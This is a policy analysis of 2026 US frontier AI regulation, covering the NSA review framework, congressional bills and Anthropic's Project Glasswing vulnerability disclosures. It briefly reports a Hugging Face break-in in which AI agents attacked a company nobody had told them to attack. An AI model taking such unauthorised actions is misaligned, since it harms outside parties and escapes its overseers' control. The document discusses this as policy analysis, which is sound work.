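Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. Liu wants the tests assessed by federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. Liu also wants published criteria for trusted partners, since a company refused early access can't currently tell why. Both changes seem compatible with keeping the tests classified,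 though an extra assessor would take up some of the 30 days.

Sources briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without defining either term. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Yet an early review would be most useful for open models, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

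Complaints about the framework usually concern Chinese models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". That is fair, since their developers, Moonshot and Alibaba, have little reason to submit models to the NSA. But his point doesn't explain why the framework should also leave out open models from American companies.

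The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing covers only its section on model review. It left the government's other powers intact, and the government soon used such powers against Anthropic. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It relies on existing laws against computer fraud, identity fraud and wire fraud, which apply the same way whether the intruder's exploit came from a model, a colleague or a book.

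In October the White House added a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which has a nonbinding accord with the leading developers. On 3 December the two sides set deadlines for four of its goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They have also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The December deadline would put auditors in place at least a year before Illinois requires them, but a company that misses it would not be breaking the law.

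Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that the industry can regulate itself effectively if the government and others take part. Fear of an order like the one against Anthropic in June gives companies a reason to cooperate, but the letter included no explanation, so it gives their auditors little guidance on what to check.

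### Bills in Congress after the midterms

The best-known federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in the House on 23 July. Democrat Lori Trahan was among its first cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes risk assessments, audits, incident reports and other duties that grow with the size of the developer. The sponsors wanted uniform national standards so that companies would not face differing state laws.

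After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, pressed for the FRONTIER Act to include language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

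The Democrats won both houses in November, and the bills have since become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious ones: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act (which Obernolte has not formally joined), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. It does not include the AI Kill Switch Act, another federal proposal. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

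The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the administration's current approach into law, which suggests they doubt that the current review is really voluntary. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. Both acts rely on independent organisations to test the models. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before the companies used them internally.

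The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. That seems to fit the break-in at Hugging Face, where agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. It fits the payroll exploit less well, because the model would have done what its user intended. As in California, it is easier to cover an agent's unintended actions than an answer that does what the user asked.

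None of these bills is close to becoming law. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January has to start again in the next one. The Democrats will then control both houses, but they will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed, although the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay the draft's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast.

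### Developer, model, use or output

| Rule | What it mainly judges | Who applies the test | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | How the developer manages catastrophic risk | The developer, plus an outside auditor in Illinois from 2028 | Penalties for failing to publish, report or comply |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The model's risks and the developer's response | The developer and outside evaluators, with checks by the Commission | Required fixes, fines or withdrawal from the market |
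| Order of 2 June 2026 | The model's cyber capabilities | The NSA director | Voluntary early access for the government |
| Revised FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act (bills) | The model | Independent organisations under a federal regulator | The government could block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The model, even before internal use | Government evaluators | The commerce secretary could block a release |

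These rules mostly require a company to have a procedure, follow it and report the results. None of them lists answers that a model may not give. Whether that is enough depends on what a law should judge, and people disagree about that.

Franklin argues for concentrating on developers. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a law can demand a lot from them without burdening everyone else. A company also has records, managers and money to pay fines, and it remains the same company when its model changes every two months. But good procedures don't guarantee good answers, and the next dangerous model may come from a company that the law leaves out. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledges that smaller developers' models may need further legislation.

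Other proposals would judge the model itself. Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act highest partly because government evaluators would test the models, though they give more weight to the Act's power to limit how fast capabilities grow. Government testing requires a developer to show more than correct paperwork, and an evaluator can notice a danger that the developer has an incentive to overlook. But a test before release produces one decision about a model that will answer billions of requests, most of them harmless. The Fable 5 shutdown showed how much ordinary work a regulator can stop with a single decision about a model. A model that passes may also become more dangerous later, when someone finds a jailbreak or gives it better tools.

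When California passed SB 53, Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that states should go after harmful uses and not tell engineers how to build their products. The firm invests in AI companies, but the argument is strong in cybersecurity, because a court can examine who owned the network and whether they gave permission. Prosecution comes after the damage, though, and many attackers live in countries that won't extradite them. In the Hugging Face case, there was no criminal user to prosecute.

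The remaining option is to regulate the output. The Law Reform Institute proposes strict controls on the most sensitive answers, which would apply to an exploit before anyone used it, without withdrawing the whole model. The main difficulty is that legislators would have to define which answers are too dangerous, and in cybersecurity those change quickly. Anthropic's own rule on finding vulnerabilities lasted about two months after its publication in July, and a legislature would probably still have been considering a bill with the same rule at that point.

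## Vulnerabilities and attacks that developers find with their own models

Developers also use their own models to search for software flaws, often before release and without the safeguards that apply to customers. When a model finds a previously unknown flaw and someone confirms it, the company has a record of a zero-day in a particular program. By then it is too late to decide whether the model may answer. The company can keep the record secret, share it or have it stolen, and it has to decide who may learn of the flaw and when.

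American export rules seldom require a licence for a bug report or an exploit on its own, so it is mostly the company that decides whether to share one, guided by the customs of the security profession.

### Project Glasswing's partners

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). It considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release without stronger safeguards, so it gave the model to about 50 partners to scan their own software. In June it added about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water and health care, from more than 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

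Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic for other companies, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of that severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

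Outsiders can't check most of the 10,000 flaws. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that companies can repair flaws they find in their own products without telling anyone, so only Anthropic's separate work on open-source software leaves a public record. The security specialist Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that "trust us" was no substitute for details.

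### From candidate to confirmed flaw

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May the model had produced 23,019 candidates, meaning unchecked crashes or suspected flaws, and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity.

A person then has to reproduce the problem, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report for the software's maintainers. Six outside security firms do most of this work. Of the first 1,752 serious-looking candidates they and Anthropic assessed, 1,587 were real flaws, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had thought. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 candidates would be as serious as the model thought.

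By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and counted 94.2% as valid. Cornelißen notes that the reviewed candidates are only about 17% of the total, and that "valid" includes duplicates and problems the maintainers don't intend to fix. The figure shows that the model rarely reports a flaw that doesn't exist, but it is weaker evidence of how many reports were worth a maintainer's time.

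Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had a much worse experience. He received 45 reports from Anthropic and assessed 34, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Results from one project can't disprove a figure based on thousands of findings, and curl's code has been scrutinized far more than most. But maintainers still have to read each wrong report carefully before rejecting it.

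### Disclosure deadlines and the backlog

The security industry usually handles new vulnerabilities through coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maintainers privately, gives them time to write a patch, and publishes the details later. By convention, the finder publishes after 90 days or about 45 days after the patch, whichever comes first. Finders usually count the 90 days from the day they notify the maintainers.

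Suppose someone reports the missing check in the furniture shop's software to its supplier on 1 March. If the supplier releases a patch on 15 March, the finder publishes around the end of April, when most shops have had time to install it. If the supplier does nothing, the finder publishes on 30 May. The deadline exists because some suppliers would otherwise never act, and customers who know about a flaw can at least switch off the affected feature.

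This arrangement works best when flaws are hard to find and are reported one at a time. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and some asked Anthropic to report more slowly. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It had confirmed another 827 serious flaws but had not yet reported them.

Anthropic's dashboard gives the totals for flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

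| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled. The backlog is growing, even though some of those reports are probably mistaken and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them.

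Critics often cite a lower number of fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 among 37,966 findings. Cornelißen explains that VulnCheck used the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the count of 629 also includes patches by maintainers who never replied to the report. The larger number better measures how much software is now safer. VulnCheck's ratio is also unfair because it divides by tens of thousands of candidates that no maintainer has seen. The company sells vulnerability data, which may explain its tone.

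Anthropic has responded partly by passing the checking on to open-source projects. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Projects that join the service get the model's reports without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports, which excludes many of those that most need help.

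Being overloaded with vulnerability reports can also lead maintainers to stop handling some of them in private. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, because of what its maintainers call an "avalanche" of reports. Anyone, including an attacker, can now read about those flaws before a patch exists. That is probably a sensible trade-off for minor flaws, provided the finder has judged the severity correctly.

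Repairs go faster when the finder owns the code and doesn't have to persuade a volunteer to fix it. In Claude Security's first three weeks, customers used a weaker model, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code.

### Flaws that someone else may find

A flaw remains exploitable while it waits in a queue. In June, VulnCheck warned that other researchers would find many of the same flaws in the meantime, and that attackers might too. Between September and November, duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that others were finding the flaws first. That may be right, but such a sudden jump could also come from a change in how Anthropic records duplicates.

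Attackers can also use AI models to find and exploit vulnerabilities. According to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*, Google confirmed in May that a criminal had used an AI model to find a way around two-factor authentication and build an exploit before any defender knew of the flaw.

So far there is little sign that attackers are using the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck credits the company with 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and knows of attacks using only two of them. VulnCheck presents this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but the low number could equally mean that disclosure is working, since most catalogued flaws have a patch. The count also can't include attacks that use flaws nobody has reported yet.

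### The cryptography statement of 5 December

The flaws found through Glasswing are mostly mistakes in particular programs. Anthropic and OpenAI's December discovery concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The companies announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there.

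The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said publicly that the weaknesses were no immediate threat and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

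Some of this had come out three days earlier, on 2 December, when the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use. They said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

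The confusion grew because Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, on 30 November, and it was unclear whether the agencies meant that attack. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, said on 3 December that the agencies' discovery was separate, new and valid. The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

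People who haven't been told the details have had to rely on hints. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that the company had been briefed and advised readers to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two families behind most older public-key encryption (Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reproduces the post). Yet the NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't be upgraded yet, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. That would be odd advice if all RSA were broken. A hospital that can afford to replace only some of its systems next year can't tell from this which to replace first.

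### Replacing an algorithm

The post-quantum standards are the nearest thing to a patch, and they are ready to use. But no single maintainer can install them for everyone, and both ends of a connection have to support the new method. Much of the web has already switched to them. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get the protection that way.

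Equipment that can't be updated is harder to move to quantum-resistant encryption, and so are machines that organisations buy now and keep for many years. The NSA warns that buying the wrong machines could mean costly replacements later. From 1 January, new purchases for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

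Nobody can protect encrypted messages that someone has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt when they can. If a spy recorded a diplomat's messages in 2024, upgrading the embassy's encryption in 2027 does not protect those messages.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Most organisations will take longer. The NCSC called for urgent action but kept its deadline for the highest-priority systems at the end of 2030. Matishak and Martin report US deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important federal systems and 2035 for the rest, while Otto gives 2030 for the whole transition. A 90-day limit on secrecy makes little sense on that timescale, but two companies and several governments will find it hard to keep a mathematical discovery secret for four years or more.

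### What governments do with flaws they learn about

When a US agency learns of a flaw that isn't publicly known, it may want to keep the flaw secret for spying. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process determines whether the government discloses it. Under the charter that the White House published in 2017, a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies weighs the flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement against how many people depend on the product and how badly attackers could hurt them. The board can decide to tell the vendor, keep the flaw for government use, or take an intermediate step, such as releasing advice on protection without the details. It reviews each retained flaw every year. The NSA, which has more use for such flaws than most of the other members, runs the secretariat.

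The process binds only agencies, so a company that finds a flaw doesn't have to submit it. The charter also allows agreements with private partners that restrict what the government may disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI did not say whether such an agreement covers their findings or whether the board has considered them.

The board also works on a small scale. In the first public count, intelligence officials reported that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2023, but they did not say how many it kept secret. Anthropic reported about 90 times as many to maintainers between May and November.

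Section 2(d) of the June 2026 executive order provides for a clearinghouse to coordinate work on vulnerabilities. It could help with Glasswing's main problem if it matched findings from several laboratories, so that a volunteer received one checked report instead of five raw ones. But a shared collection of unpatched flaws would be extremely attractive to thieves. Companies would also need to know whether the NSA could use those flaws in its own operations. Without a clear answer, a foreign supplier might reasonably prefer to hear from the finder directly.

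Since September 2021, Chinese law has required makers of network products, including software, to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. People who find a flaw may not publish details before a patch is ready unless they first consult the maker and the authorities. They also may not disclose an unpublished flaw to any foreigner other than the product's maker. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concluded in 2023 that the reports reach the Ministry of State Security, which conducts hacking operations abroad.

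The ministry has shown that it expects companies to tell it about vulnerabilities early. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud division discovered the Log4Shell vulnerability in November 2021 and reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j, as coordinated disclosure requires. The following month the ministry suspended a partnership with the division for six months because the division had not promptly told the government.

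These rules affect American finders too. When the researcher in Chicago reports her flaw to the Chinese company behind the messaging app, the company has two days to tell its government, which may learn of the flaw weeks before users get a patch. A laboratory that reports hundreds of flaws in Chinese products would give the ministry hundreds of zero-days, at least for a short time. Reporting is still usually the better choice, because withholding the flaws would leave users exposed, but the ministry's early access is a reason to send a proposed patch with each report.

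### Withholding and publication

The case for withholding the method is strong for the December weaknesses, because attackers could use a published method at once, while defenders need years to replace what it breaks. Announcing that a weakness exists also helps rivals, who learn that a search is worth the money. The companies and agencies accepted that risk to get organisations to act, and they were probably right, since few would have hurried without a warning.

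The objection is that almost nobody can check how those who know about the new weaknesses are using that knowledge. They include companies that can protect their own systems first and the NSA, whose work includes breaking codes. The Next Web cites a report that Anthropic has placed about six engineers inside the NSA to adapt Mythos for its operations, possibly including attacks on foreign networks. Nothing public suggests that the NSA is exploiting the new weaknesses, but the public statements could be the same if it were.

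Cryptographers also have a practical reason to dislike secrecy. They trust a method because many people have tried to break it and published the results. Anthropic and OpenAI make this argument themselves, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This argument supports looking for weaknesses, but it also counts against keeping them secret for long.

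How long a vulnerability or attack can stay secret depends on how soon someone else finds it. In a 2017 study of more than 200 zero-day exploits, RAND estimated that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. People did the searching then, and if several laboratories now run similar models over the same code and mathematics, the rate is likely to be much higher.

Two laboratories found weaknesses separately, which is also some evidence that the secret will not last. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the companies said only that each had found weaknesses, not that they had found the same one. They also have comparable models, and any laboratory testing such a model would naturally try it on widely used cryptography. But a third laboratory with a comparable model would probably do the same, and the companies acknowledge that American laboratories are not the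 only ones. If Chinese developers are months behind, the secret may last for months, while the migration will take years.

Anthropic, by contrast, showed its lattice results to a group of outside cryptographers and to the government, then published them for others to examine. It could publish them because the attack has no practical use yet. A similar outside group could review the withheld findings in confidence and say publicly whether the official advice fits the danger and which kinds of system should move first. The companies could also set a date for reconsidering publication, which the December statement lacks. Coordinated disclosure, for comparison, gives a software supplier 90 days.
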